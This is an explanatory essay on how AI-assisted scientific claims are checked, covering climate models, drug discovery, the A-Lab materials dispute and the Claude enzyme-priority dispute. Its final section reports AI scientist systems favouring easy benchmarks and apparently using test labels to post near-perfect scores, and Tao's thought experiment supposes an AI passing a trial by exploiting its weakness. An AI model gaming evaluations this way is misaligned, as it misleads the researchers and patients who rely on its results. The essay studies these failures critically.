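Tuning can indeed produce the right results for the wrong reasons. Suppose that warming equals the net heating of the Earth multiplied by the climate's sensitivity to heating. Greenhouse gases add heat, while particles of air pollution reflect sunlight and offset some of it. The following two models use made-up values:

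| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse heating so far (watts per square metre) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Cooling from pollution (watts per square metre) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Warming per watt per square metre | 0.5°C | 0.6°C |
| Warming so far | 1.2°C | 1.2°C |
| Future warming with 5 watts of greenhouse heating and clean air | 2.5°C | 3.0°C |

The models give similar results for the past but different ones for the future, so this is another case of underdetermination. But scientists can measure how much sunlight the particles reflect, which would help them choose between the models. In *How Science Works* (Highfield, 2026), the computational scientist Peter Coveney says that even tunable parameters in physics-based models "represent some kind of mechanism". This is a good answer to the critic, because people can separately test a number that stands for something in the world.

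Even so, a model made of meaningful parts can give a misleading answer. Coveney's team examined CovidSim, an epidemic model that influenced the British government's decisions on lockdown in 2020, and counted 940 parameters. The predictions could be up to three times as uncertain as the inputs. For one scenario, the average death toll across the team's many runs was almost twice that of the single run in an influential report. The team traced between half and two-thirds of the variation in predicted deaths to three parameters, including the assumed effectiveness of social distancing. Testing the parts one at a time would not have revealed how large their combined error could be, but the team could work out which parts mattered most because each had a meaning.

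### Testing AI models on past and simulated climates

Developers can also test AI climate models on climates whose outcomes are already known, for example by holding back the most recent, warmest years from training. Sun and colleagues cite work in which AI models' short-term forecasts held up relatively well under climate change. But the recent past is only slightly warmer than the decades before it, and it contains few of the worst events. A flood with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year has only about a 4% chance of appearing in 40 years of data from one place.

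Some projections from physics-based climate models can now be checked against observations. In Cleaning Up's *The State of the Climate 2026* (2026), climate scientist Zeke Hausfather discusses the surprising accuracy of early climate models. A model's success at predicting the planet's average temperature is weaker evidence that it can predict rainfall in one city. AI climate models are too new to have a comparable record.

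Physics-based models can also simulate thousands of years of weather, including climates much warmer than today's. Researchers can train a network on the cooler part of a simulation, test it on the warmer part and know the correct answer in every case. Sun and colleagues suggest checking whether a network produces rare events as often as they occur in hundreds of years or more of simulated weather, and whether those events make physical sense.

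A network that failed such a test would be hard to trust in the real climate, but passing would show only that it can reproduce the physics-based model, including that model's mistakes. If the physics-based model predicts 2.5°C of warming when the real Earth would warm by 3°C, a perfect copy will make the same error. Scientists can therefore use a simulated climate to test whether a network can extrapolate, but not whether its projection is true. Evidence for the projection still has to come from the physics-based model's chain.

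*AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) describes a use of AI that avoids some of this difficulty. A fast network predicts which simulations are heading towards an extreme event, and a physics-based climate model then simulates the event. As in the knot study, the network guides the search but doesn't supply the evidence. A wrong prediction wastes computing time, but the weather is still calculated from physical equations.

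### Auditing a model's parts without opening the network

Schneider's argument doesn't depend on mechanistic interpretability, because people can audit a chain without it. In a hybrid model, they can give the cloud network a temperature and a humidity and compare the rain it predicts with measurements. This tests the output of one part of the model. Mechanistic interpretability would identify the neurons and steps inside the network that produce the prediction. Even if researchers understood those steps completely, they might find that the steps get clouds wrong.

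In *Earning Credibility in AI-Driven Climate Science* (2026), the philosopher Ryan O'Loughlin argues that trust in climate models depends on "component-level understanding", the ability to identify which part of a model is responsible for its behaviour. Scientists can then ask what would happen if they changed that part. Climate modellers have done this to learn how a scheme for cloud droplets and ice affected one model's sensitivity to greenhouse gases. O'Loughlin also applies the idea to neural networks. For example, without knowing what each neuron responds to, researchers can trace an unstable simulation to a layer that has no physical constraints.

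AIFS makes its whole forecast with a single network, so it has no separate cloud scheme to replace or test. To audit it step by step, researchers would first have to use mechanistic interpretability to identify the steps inside the network. They would then have to test whether each step still holds in a warmer climate, as they would with a human-written formula.

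## Drugs that pass tests before their mechanism is known

Drug companies can test a drug on patients before selling it, and doctors have long used treatments that worked in such tests even when nobody could explain them. Danish psychiatrists ran a placebo-controlled trial of lithium for mania in 1954, and lithium came into wide use over the following decades. Researchers are still unsure why it stabilises moods. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed how it relieves pain. It stops the body making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation.

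### London's case for accuracy over explanation

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London used examples like these to argue against a general rule that medical AI must be explainable. Doctors know so little about the causes of disease, he argued, that a careful test is usually a better guide than a theory. Surgeons once removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because of a theory about how to stop the cancer returning, and only clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. Researchers also had plausible reasons to expect beta-carotene and vitamin A to prevent lung cancer. In a trial of people at high risk, those who took the supplements developed more lung cancer than those who took a placebo, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

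London reasoned that if explanations are this unreliable, doctors should choose the most accurate system available. A hospital that prefers a less accurate model because people can follow its reasoning will miss more diseases, so it needs to show that patients gain something in return.

London did not think a high score justifies every use of a model. In one well-known case, a neural network ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than the others. This was correct, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The ranking would help predict deaths under current practice, but a doctor who used it to decide who could safely go home might kill people. London's remedy was to approve each system only for the task people had tested it on. That would have prevented the mistake, although researchers noticed the problem because a more readable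 model trained on similar data contained a rule linking asthma with lower risk.

The main objection is that an accurate model doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, because doctors must decide whether to follow it. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time. An opaque model is right 95% of the time, but the doctor follows it in half of cases, chosen without regard to whether it is right. Together they are right 87.5% of the time. If a simpler model is right 90% of the time and the doctor follows it in 90% of cases, they are right 89% of the time. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even an approximate account of an opaque model's reasoning can make doctors and AI more accurate together.

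This objection is a reason to measure what happens to patients when doctors use the model, as London also recommended, rather than to require that anyone understand it. A hospital could compare the two models in a trial and adopt whichever led to better health, without first deciding how much explanations help.

### How a network found halicin

Laboratories searching for new antibiotics can quickly test each molecule on bacteria, so a wrong guess wastes little time. In 2020, Jonathan Stokes and colleagues reported in *Cell* that a neural network had helped them find an antibiotic, which they named halicin. They had trained the network on 2,335 molecules after measuring whether each one inhibited the growth of the bacterium *E. coli*.

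*A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* (2026) calls this type of network a directed message-passing network. It represents a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, with numbers describing each atom's properties. In each round of calculation, information moves one bond further. In ethanol, for example, two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom form a chain. After one round, the numbers for the end carbon reflect its neighbour, and after two rounds they also reflect the oxygen. The network then combines the numbers for the whole molecule into a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the molecule inhibits growth.

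Stokes and colleagues scored a library of about 6,000 drugs and drug candidates, then a selection of more than 107 million molecules from a much larger database. They tested only a few of them:

| Molecules | Tested | Inhibited growth |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 2,335 | 120 (5%) |
| Highest-scoring in the drug library | 99 | 51 (52%) |
| Lowest-scoring in the drug library | 63 | 2 (3%) |
| Chosen from the 107 million | 23 | 8 (35%) |

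The network was wrong about nearly half of the molecules it ranked highest in the drug library, but following its ranking was still about ten times as productive as testing molecules like those in the training set. According to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics* (2020), the team also considered each molecule's structure and availability when choosing, not just its score.

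Testing the lowest-scoring molecules was sensible, because a network that filters drugs can discard good candidates. Two of the 63 tested inhibited growth, so a low score did not prove a molecule useless. If the same share, about 3%, of the roughly 5,900 untested drugs in the library also inhibited growth, the team missed nearly 180 of them, though two successes are too few for a precise estimate.

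Halicin came from the drug library, as a candidate for a different use. It killed several kinds of dangerous bacteria in the laboratory and treated infections in mice. The network had learned only from measurements of bacterial growth, so its score didn't show how halicin worked, and the researchers had to find that out with experiments. Bacteria maintain a difference in acidity across their membranes and use it as a source of energy. *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs* (2021) reports that halicin removes this difference and that it was very effective against the bacterium that causes tuberculosis.

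### Enterololin and a prediction about its target

AI helped at a different stage in the development of enterololin, another antibiotic from Stokes's laboratory. The team wanted to treat a type of *E. coli* that often lives in people with inflammatory bowel disease. This *E. coli* is becoming resistant to existing antibiotics, which also kill many harmless gut bacteria. The team found enterololin through a fairly conventional search. *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* (2026) describes how they tested whether about 11,000 molecules could stop the *E. coli* growing, then narrowed down the successful ones by size, structure and other chemical properties.

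The team then had to discover how enterololin worked, which can take years. They used DiffDock, a model that predicts how a small molecule attaches to a protein. DiffDock starts with the molecule in a random position and repeatedly adjusts the molecule's position, orientation and shape towards an arrangement like those in its training data. It predicted that enterololin attaches to LolCDE, a group of proteins that helps bacteria move lipoproteins to the right place. Bacteria need these lipoproteins to build their outer membrane.

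That prediction alone would have been weak evidence. Similar models can rely on memorized training data, as AlphaFold 3 and three others did when they placed ATP in a pocket that could no longer hold it. LolCDE was also an unsurprising answer, because the laboratory had already found abaucin, an antibiotic that interferes with the same transport system, and was looking for more.

Catacutan and colleagues (Nature Microbiology, 2025) tested the prediction in several ways. They exposed *E. coli* to enterololin until resistant bacteria emerged, then looked for the mutations responsible. If the drug works by blocking LolCDE, bacteria with altered LolCDE should be more likely to survive it, and most of the mutations were in two of the genes that encode LolCDE. The researchers also measured how the drug changed gene activity, and used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to reduce the bacteria's supply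 of the suspected target. Both experiments suggested that enterololin acts on lipoprotein transport.

The mutations are particularly good evidence because bacteria can become resistant in many other ways, such as by pumping a drug out. If DiffDock had been wrong, the mutations would probably not have clustered in those two genes. The mutations don't confirm the exact position DiffDock predicted for the molecule, since a mutation elsewhere in LolCDE might also protect the bacteria.

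Enterololin suppressed infections in mice and largely spared their other gut bacteria, but the team had to give it with a second substance that made the infecting bacteria's outer membrane easier to penetrate. Knowing its target does not show that enterololin will be safe or effective in people.

### Why a drug works and why a model chose it

A drug's mechanism is what it does in the body or, for an antibiotic, in the bacteria. A model selects the drug because something in its calculation produced a high score. Halicin's mechanism is the loss of the acidity difference, while its high score must have come from some pattern in the molecule's structure, because structure was the network's only input. *Antibacterial Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a hypothesis that certain fragments of a molecule largely determine such scores.

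Researchers could know exactly which fragment raised halicin's score without knowing what halicin does to bacteria. A complete account of halicin's mechanism would also not help them judge the network's next suggestion. A doctor worried about side effects needs to know the mechanism, but a chemist deciding whether to trust the network on an unfamiliar family of molecules would benefit more from knowing the network's reasons.

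Researchers who study how a model works may find a clue to a biological mechanism, as they have with biomarkers, which are measurable signs of disease. But they still have to test that clue on living things, as Catacutan and colleagues did with DiffDock's prediction.

### What a trial in patients can establish

Some drugs that AI helped to create have reached patients. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. In a trial published in Nature Medicine in 2025, 71 patients in China took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Researchers measured how much air the patients could forcefully breathe out after a deep breath. On average, this volume rose by 98 millilitres in the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20 millilitres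 in the 17 on placebo.

The result is encouraging but uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 11 to 186 millilitres for the treated patients and from −116 to 76 for the others. A rough calculation from those figures puts the benefit between −11 and 248 millilitres, so the drug might do nothing. The trial mainly tested safety, and only a larger one can settle whether the drug works. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that chemists designed with physics simulations and machine learning, is further along in testing. The drug company Takeda announced in December 2025 that the pill had succeeded in two phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually come before approval.

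A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison group. With enough patients, the groups will be similar in age, severity of illness and all other characteristics, including those nobody has thought to measure. If the treated patients do better by more than chance can explain, the treatment is the likely cause. The X-ray networks could use the lettering on images because COVID images and ordinary ones came from different places. Random assignment removes such differences between the groups. The test is also independent of any model that suggested the drug, because the model's prediction does not affect whether patients recover or die.

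How much a successful trial proves still depends on which drugs are tested. Suppose a trial passes 90% of working drugs and 2.5% of useless ones. If 50 out of 100 drugs work, about 45 working drugs and one useless one will pass. If only five work, four or five working drugs will pass along with two or three useless ones, so about a third of the drugs that pass will be useless. A developer who understands a drug's mechanism may be able to choose better candidates. But a second trial can also solve the problem, because fewer than one useless drug in a thousand would pass two independent trials by luck.

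Rare harms are much harder to detect. In a trial that gives a drug to 3,000 people, a side effect that affects one person in 10,000 has about a 74% chance of not appearing. If five million people later take the drug, it will harm about 500 of them. A two-year trial cannot detect damage that takes ten years to develop. Trials often leave out pregnant women, very old people and patients with several illnesses, so their doctors have to guess whether the results apply.

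Even among the patients in the trial, a good average can hide effects that differ from patient to patient. A drug that saves 20 patients in every 100 and harms nobody may produce the same survival rate as one that saves 30 and kills 10 who would otherwise have lived.

Knowing the mechanism helps with some of these problems, but not reliably. For example, prostaglandins protect the stomach lining, so Vane's discovery helped explain why aspirin can cause stomach bleeding. But it did not lead doctors to expect Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. American researchers linked the syndrome to aspirin around 1980 by comparing children who had developed it with children who had not. This was about nine years after Vane's discovery and some eighty years after aspirin went on sale.

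### Tao's cancer treatment that nobody understands

Rentosertib and zasocitinib each act on a target that researchers had identified before the trials began. In his lecture *Math 2.0*, given at Caltech on 9 October 2026, Tao (2026) considered a future in which people might have no such knowledge. *陶哲轩：数学2.0时代已至* (文婷, 2026) recounts his thought experiment, in which someone asks an advanced AI system to find a cancer treatment that will pass a phase 3 trial. After a great deal of computing, the system proposes a mixture of unknown chemicals. A mathematical model predicts that the mixture will kill cancer cells, Lean verifies the reasoning, and the mixture passes its trial. Nobody knows how the system found the mixture, or whether the system has found a real treatment or exploited a weakness in the trial.

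Tao asks whether people about to have the injection would want at least one cancer expert to understand how it works, one mathematician to understand the reasoning behind the model, or one scientist to understand the AI system that found it. Any of these would be reassuring, but the three experts would know very different things. Only the cancer expert would know what the mixture does to a patient. The mathematician could explain why the model predicts that cancer cells will die, but the prediction is useful only if real cells behave like the model, which Lean can't check either.

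Tao's worry about exploiting the trial arises because the person wanted a cure but asked for something that would pass a trial. The size of that gap depends on what the trial measures. A treatment that delayed tumour growth on scans without helping patients live longer could pass a trial based on scans. A trial that counted deaths over five years would be much harder to game, because survival is most of what patients want. Even then, a treatment could extend lives during the trial and cause fatal damage later.

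A week after the Caltech lecture, Tao raised the same concern about electricity grids, air traffic control and chip design, according to 凤凰网's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给AI，危险可能很快到来* (2026). He considers the risk more manageable in pure mathematics, where people can usually verify a proof formally. A solution to a practical problem might be perfect in a mathematical model but fail to do what people need because the model omits something about the world.

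### The dying patient and the question of who answers

Critics of the thought experiment replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer, which has spread to other parts of the body, would of course take the treatment. For that patient, this is hard to dispute. Suppose the treatment raises the chance of surviving five years from 10% to 30%. A hidden side effect that kills one patient in a thousand would barely reduce that benefit, and most of the patients might not live long enough to experience harm that takes twenty years to appear.

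But the reply depends on how ill the patient is. If a drug lowers a healthy person's risk of dying over the next five years from 1% to 0.9%, the same side effect would cancel the whole benefit. A drug's unknown effects matter more when more healthy people might take it.

In *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (2026), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman thinks the dying patient distracts from the real issue. She argues that understanding will always look optional if people treat it as a state of mind separate from the cure. She is more concerned with what happens when something goes wrong. Someone has to be accountable for a scientific claim, which for her means being able to describe what it rests on and answer challenges to it. There may be nobody able to do this if the treatment passed by exploiting a weakness in the trial, or if a paper's authors cannot explain its claims.

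Hullman attributes the opposing view partly to the "value-free ideal", the belief that scientists should judge evidence without considering ethical or social values. Under that ideal, it shouldn't matter who makes a claim as long as the claim is correct. She replies that criticism and accountability are part of how science produces knowledge, so scientists still need them after a machine has verified a result.

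Her argument is strongest when the check might be wrong. If everyone could be certain that a treatment was safe and effective, nobody would have much to answer for. A phase 3 trial cannot give that certainty, so somebody must investigate when patients report a harm that did not appear in the trial.

That person doesn't always need to know the mechanism. When researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, health officials warned parents not to give it to children with flu or chickenpox, and cases fell sharply, although nobody knew how aspirin contributed to the illness. This was possible because there was a system for collecting reports and an authority able to act on them. A company selling Tao's mixture could likewise monitor patients and withdraw it if they came to harm.

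If the company knew which chemical in the mixture caused the harm and how, it might be able to remove that chemical, lower the dose or identify the patients most at risk. Without that knowledge, it might have to choose between withdrawing a treatment that keeps some people alive and continuing to sell one that it knows is killing others.

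## A materials robot and an enzyme search: testing whether a discovery is new

Scientists who announce a discovery are claiming that it is new as well as real, and an experiment can show that a finding is real without showing that it is new. In 2023 a robotic laboratory in California appeared to have made 41 new materials in 17 days. In September 2026 Anthropic credited Claude with discovering a previously unknown enzyme system in viral DNA. Other scientists soon disputed both claims.

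### How A-Lab read its X-ray patterns

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes solid compounds from powders. Researchers give it a target, usually a crystal that calculations predict to be stable. Models trained on published recipes suggest ingredients and a temperature. Robots then mix the powders, heat them for four hours, grind the product and measure it with X-rays. If the target makes up less than half of the product, an algorithm proposes another recipe.

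Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials, or 71%. They believed nobody had previously reported 52 of the 58.

The X-ray measurement works because atoms in a crystal form evenly spaced layers. X-rays reflected from successive layers reinforce one another only at certain angles, which follow Bragg's law:

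λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers, and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. With a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms and layers 4.2 ångströms apart, θ is about 10.6°. Instruments record twice this angle, so a peak appears at about 21.1°. A crystal has many sets of layers and produces a pattern of peaks, which chemists use to help identify it. A powder often contains several compounds, whose patterns overlap.

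In A-Lab, a neural network first identified the compounds in each sample. It was trained on simulated patterns, 200 for each known compound with the relevant elements and 200 for the target. The team simulated the target's patterns from its predicted structure because no measured structure was available.

A second program then carried out a Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the sample until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. A common measure of the mismatch is

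R = √( Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − cᵢ)² / Σ wᵢyᵢ² )

where yᵢ is the measured intensity at each angle, cᵢ is the calculated intensity, and wᵢ gives more weight to more precise measurements. Normally a chemist decides what to adjust and inspects the fit. A-Lab used an AI agent, trained to make R small in as few steps as possible. Szymanski and colleagues explain in their supplementary information that they trained this agent on eight patterns from samples of a single compound and tested it on three samples of one two-compound mixture.

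The X-ray patterns were physical measurements, independent of the model that had predicted the targets. But the conclusion that a sample contained its target came from two more models, and it needed checking too.

### What chemists found when they rechecked

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined all 41 compounds and two more that the A-Lab researchers had finished by hand. The critics, who included Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London, concluded that none of the 43 was new. They found at least one problem with 35 of the 36 that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes.

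| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Very poor fit to the X-ray pattern | 18 |
| Fitted structure differed from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence that the atoms were arranged as predicted | 24 |
| Correctly identified, but already reported | 3 |

The most common problem concerned how metal atoms are arranged in a crystal. In an ordered crystal, each metal has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two metals are mixed at random over the same positions. The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated structures that contains only ordered crystals, because standard calculations cannot assign a fraction of an atom to a position. Real crystals are often disordered, and chemists had already made the disordered version of many of the targets.

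One example is Mg₃NiO₄, a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen. In the predicted crystal, layers containing nickel alternate with layers that have none. Layers of the same kind are 4.2 ångströms apart, so the X-ray diffraction pattern should have a peak at 21.1°. If the metals are mixed at random, all the layers are the same on average, and reflections from neighbouring layers cancel at that angle, leaving no peak. The measured pattern had no peak there.

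The size of the crystal's repeating unit shows what the sample probably was. This unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and a random mixture falls between them in proportion to its nickel content. The sample's value was 4.203, which gives a nickel share of

(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

This is close to the one in four that the formula Mg₃NiO₄ requires. The sample therefore had the right elements in roughly the right proportions, but chemists had studied such random mixtures for years.

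An overall score such as R can easily hide this kind of error. Suppose a model with an R of 10% predicts a small peak that is absent from the data, and the mismatch adds 0.001 to R². R rises only to about 10.5%. An agent rewarded for reducing R would gain little reward from correcting that peak, even if the claim of a new material depends on it.

Sometimes A-Lab's X-ray measurements could not have shown whether a compound was new. For one compound of magnesium, vanadium, copper and oxygen, the peak that would distinguish the new version from the known one lies at 9.3°, but A-Lab's scans started at 10°. In another target, tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered version has nearly the same pattern as the disordered one, which chemists reported in the 1980s.

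Leeman and colleagues argue that A-Lab looked only for evidence that the target was present. Anyone claiming a new material must also show that known materials do not explain the pattern equally well. For a target containing barium, zirconium and tin, for instance, the critics got a much better fit from two unreacted ingredients and two known compounds.

The critics found the errors by looking at the published X-ray patterns. Inspecting A-Lab's neural networks might have explained why they accepted these targets, but it could not have supplied the missing measurements below 10°.

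### The correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, accepted early on that a person could do a better refinement. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he replied that the paper aimed to "demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory can achieve".

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, in January 2026, more than two years after the original paper. They explain that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one of the 41 compounds because it had been in the training data by mistake, so it was not new even to the platform. They also re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. This confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and left four inconclusive.

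The paper's title is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* and no longer includes the word "novel". The paper acknowledges that the same or closely related compositions had already been reported for many of the targets.

| | Original paper, 2023 | Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | Corrected paper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 58 | 57 |
| Targets made | 41 | 3 | 36 |
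| New to science | Most | None | No claim |

Much of the gap between 3 and 36 comes from how success is defined. Szymanski and colleagues count a sample if it contains either the ordered or a disordered version of the target. That standard is reasonable for testing whether a robot can make a compound with a given composition, but not for claiming a new material that is new only in its order.

The two groups also disagree about the facts. Szymanski and colleagues say they could fit each of the 36 patterns satisfactorily only by including the target, whereas the critics thought many of the original fits were meaningless. The critics had to reconstruct the data from published plots and do not claim their own fits are definitive. The reviewed re-analysis is therefore probably better evidence of what was in the samples, but it does not show that any of the materials was new.

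The three targets that the critics accept as successes had appeared in the literature between 2021 and 2023. Google DeepMind, whose predictions A-Lab's team had also consulted, trained its model on a list of known crystals from 2021. The model predicted the three materials although they were not in its training data, which was a real achievement, but they were not new, because other chemists had already made them.

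### What the Claude agents found

Anthropic formed a biology research group in the spring of 2026 and built a laboratory for it. On 23 September, the company announced one of the group's first results in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), saying that Claude had reached the result "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

The search used about 950 Claude agents and took 21 hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*. The agents found a pattern of repeated DNA around a known enzyme, not a new enzyme. Anthropic says nobody had described this pattern before. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that an agent spotted the repeats "by eye", which presumably means by reading the sequence rather than running a repeat-finding program.

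The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA, and the pattern occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic compares the pattern to CRISPR, a series of repeats in bacterial DNA separated by fragments of viral DNA. Bacteria use those fragments to recognise and destroy the same viruses, and scientists have turned the system into a gene-editing tool.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that human scientists do all the laboratory work. The scientists test hypotheses that the agents produce. Anthropic's announcement makes clear that the experiments have not yet established what the enzyme system does.

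Confirming that the repeats exist is much easier than finding out what they do. Anyone with the viral DNA can look for them. If DNA were a random string of its four letters, two given 30-letter stretches would match about once in 10¹⁸ times, so long repeats are very unlikely to be a coincidence. But DNA can also be duplicated by accident, and the copies may have no use. Researchers noticed the CRISPR repeats in 1987, and an experiment showed that they protect bacteria against viruses 20 years later. One biologist complained in a widely shared post that finding odd genes near repeats is often the easy part, and the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed.

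### The dispute with a Copenhagen biologist

Within days, Mario Rodriguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, challenged Anthropic's account. He claimed that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work, according to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports that he had studied the enzyme system for four years and suspects that Claude benefited from important findings his team had given it.

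Anthropic's announcement, updated on 7 October, still calls the system novel and says that Claude needed only high-level direction. The dispute remained open in mid-October. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reported Mestre's claim that his unpublished doctoral work had already described the pattern, and Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026) covered his complaint the same day.

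Mestre could have found the pattern first even if Claude found it without his help, so each part of the dispute needs different evidence. The DNA sequence alone can show only whether the repeats exist.

| Claim | Evidence that could settle it | Would inspecting Claude's internals help? |
|---|---|---|
| The repeats exist | The viral DNA | No |
| Nobody had published the pattern | Papers, theses and databases | No |
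| Nobody had found the pattern | Other researchers' dated notes, drafts and data | No |
| Claude needed only high-level direction | Staff instructions and the agents' logs | No |
| Claude did not use the Copenhagen findings | Training data, the agents' logs and repeat searches | Perhaps, but not alone |

### Who found it first

Dated drafts of Mestre's doctoral work could show what he knew before September. Experts would have to compare them closely with Anthropic's result, because someone can study an enzyme for years without noticing the repeats around it. If his drafts describe the same repeats, he found them first. Scientists often credit whoever publishes first, which could still be Anthropic, but readers who see the word "discovers" will probably assume that nobody else knew.

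A literature search can disprove a claim of novelty by finding a single earlier report, but it can never completely prove that claim. A-Lab's team checked its targets against a database drawn from more than 24,000 publications and a handbook of known substances, and still missed earlier work. The same material can also be listed under different formulas. A-Lab's tin compound was Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, while a crystal database lists the known version as SnSbPb₂O₆.₅. The proportions are identical, but a simple text search for one formula would not find the other.

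### Whether Claude found it independently

The match between Claude's result and Mestre's is only weak evidence that Claude used his work, since two independent searches of the same viral DNA may find the same repeats. A shared mistake, or an identical arbitrary choice about which sequences to include, would be much stronger evidence because the DNA would not explain it.

The strength of the evidence depends on how likely Claude was to find the pattern without help. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 5% chance that Mestre's findings reached the version of Claude that ran the search. Suppose also that the search would find the pattern 80% of the time with those findings and 20% of the time without them. After learning of the match, that person should raise the 5% to

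(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

If the search would succeed 80% of the time either way, the match should not change the estimate at all.

Findings shared with Claude in a conversation do not automatically enter a later model's training data. Anthropic would need to establish whether it kept the Copenhagen team's conversations and whether it trained on them before the search. OpenAI could not fully answer a similar question about its Navier–Stokes proof. Mestre's team could help by listing what it told Claude and when.

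Claude could also have come across related work during the search. The logs should record which papers and databases the agents opened, what instructions Anthropic's scientists gave them, and what led an agent to the repeats. Auditors use similar records to check papers written by AI systems. The logs would be the best evidence on whether Claude received only high-level direction, but they would not show what it had learned in training.

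Anthropic could test for independence by repeating the search many times with a version of Claude never trained on the Copenhagen conversations. If this version often found the pattern, Claude would evidently not need Mestre's findings to find it, though the original run might still have used them. Repeated failures would be harder to interpret, especially if this version was an older, less capable model.

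Inspecting Claude's internals would probably add less. Researchers might find that the model had information about the repeats before the search began, but a network's weights don't record where information came from. Claude could have learned it from a public paper or a private conversation, and researchers would still need the training data to trace the source. They would also have to show that the agents used the information.

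This matters for judging Claude's abilities, though it doesn't affect whether the repeats are real or what biologists may eventually learn from them. If Claude can find such patterns unaided in 21 hours, biologists have good reason to run the same search on thousands of other enzymes. But if it found this one because a biologist had already told it where to look, the result is poor evidence that it would succeed with an enzyme nobody has studied.

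## Papers written by AI scientist systems

Logs could help determine how much assistance Claude had in finding the DNA repeats. They matter even more when an AI system runs a whole study and writes the paper, because readers then see only what the system included. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how much readers miss as a result. An AI auditor that read only the papers was barely better than chance at identifying flawed studies.

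### From an idea to a finished paper

An AI scientist system is a language model inside a program that takes it through the stages of research. The user supplies a task, and the model searches the literature, proposes an idea, writes and runs code to test it, and revises the code when the results are poor. The system then scores its experiments, develops the most promising ones and writes a paper about them. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that most systems also divide the work among several agents, usually including a critic, and keep a shared memory.

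King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves the term "AI scientist" for systems that also revise their hypotheses in light of their results, so a language model that writes a research paper doesn't necessarily qualify.

Papers written by AI scientist systems have passed peer review, including one by Sakana AI's The AI Scientist v2 that was reviewed for a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. But peer review is a weak test of outputs, since reviewers usually judge the manuscript alone. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) points out that authors control the manuscript and can emphasise favourable settings or omit failed experiments. Human authors do this too, but an AI system can run far more experiments to choose from. A reviewer who reads that a method scored 80% can't tell whether it was the only method tried or the best of fifty.

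### An invented task and four possible flaws

Luo and his colleagues studied The AI Scientist v2 and another open-source system, Agent Laboratory. They invented a task so that neither system could have memorised the answers. Each item is a row of coloured shapes that either satisfies a hidden rule or doesn't. For example, the rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth position. The systems had to develop a method for predicting which rows satisfy the rule.

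The first possible flaw was choosing easy benchmarks. The researchers made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names and asked each system to pick four. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, regardless of their difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its picks from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see the best previous score on each dataset, compared with 18% when it could not. Easy datasets had higher previous scores, so it seems to have favoured datasets with high scores.

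The researchers reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels to find out whether the systems had used those labels during training. Even a perfect method would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious. Agent Laboratory exceeded this limit in one of its 20 runs, by one point. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs.

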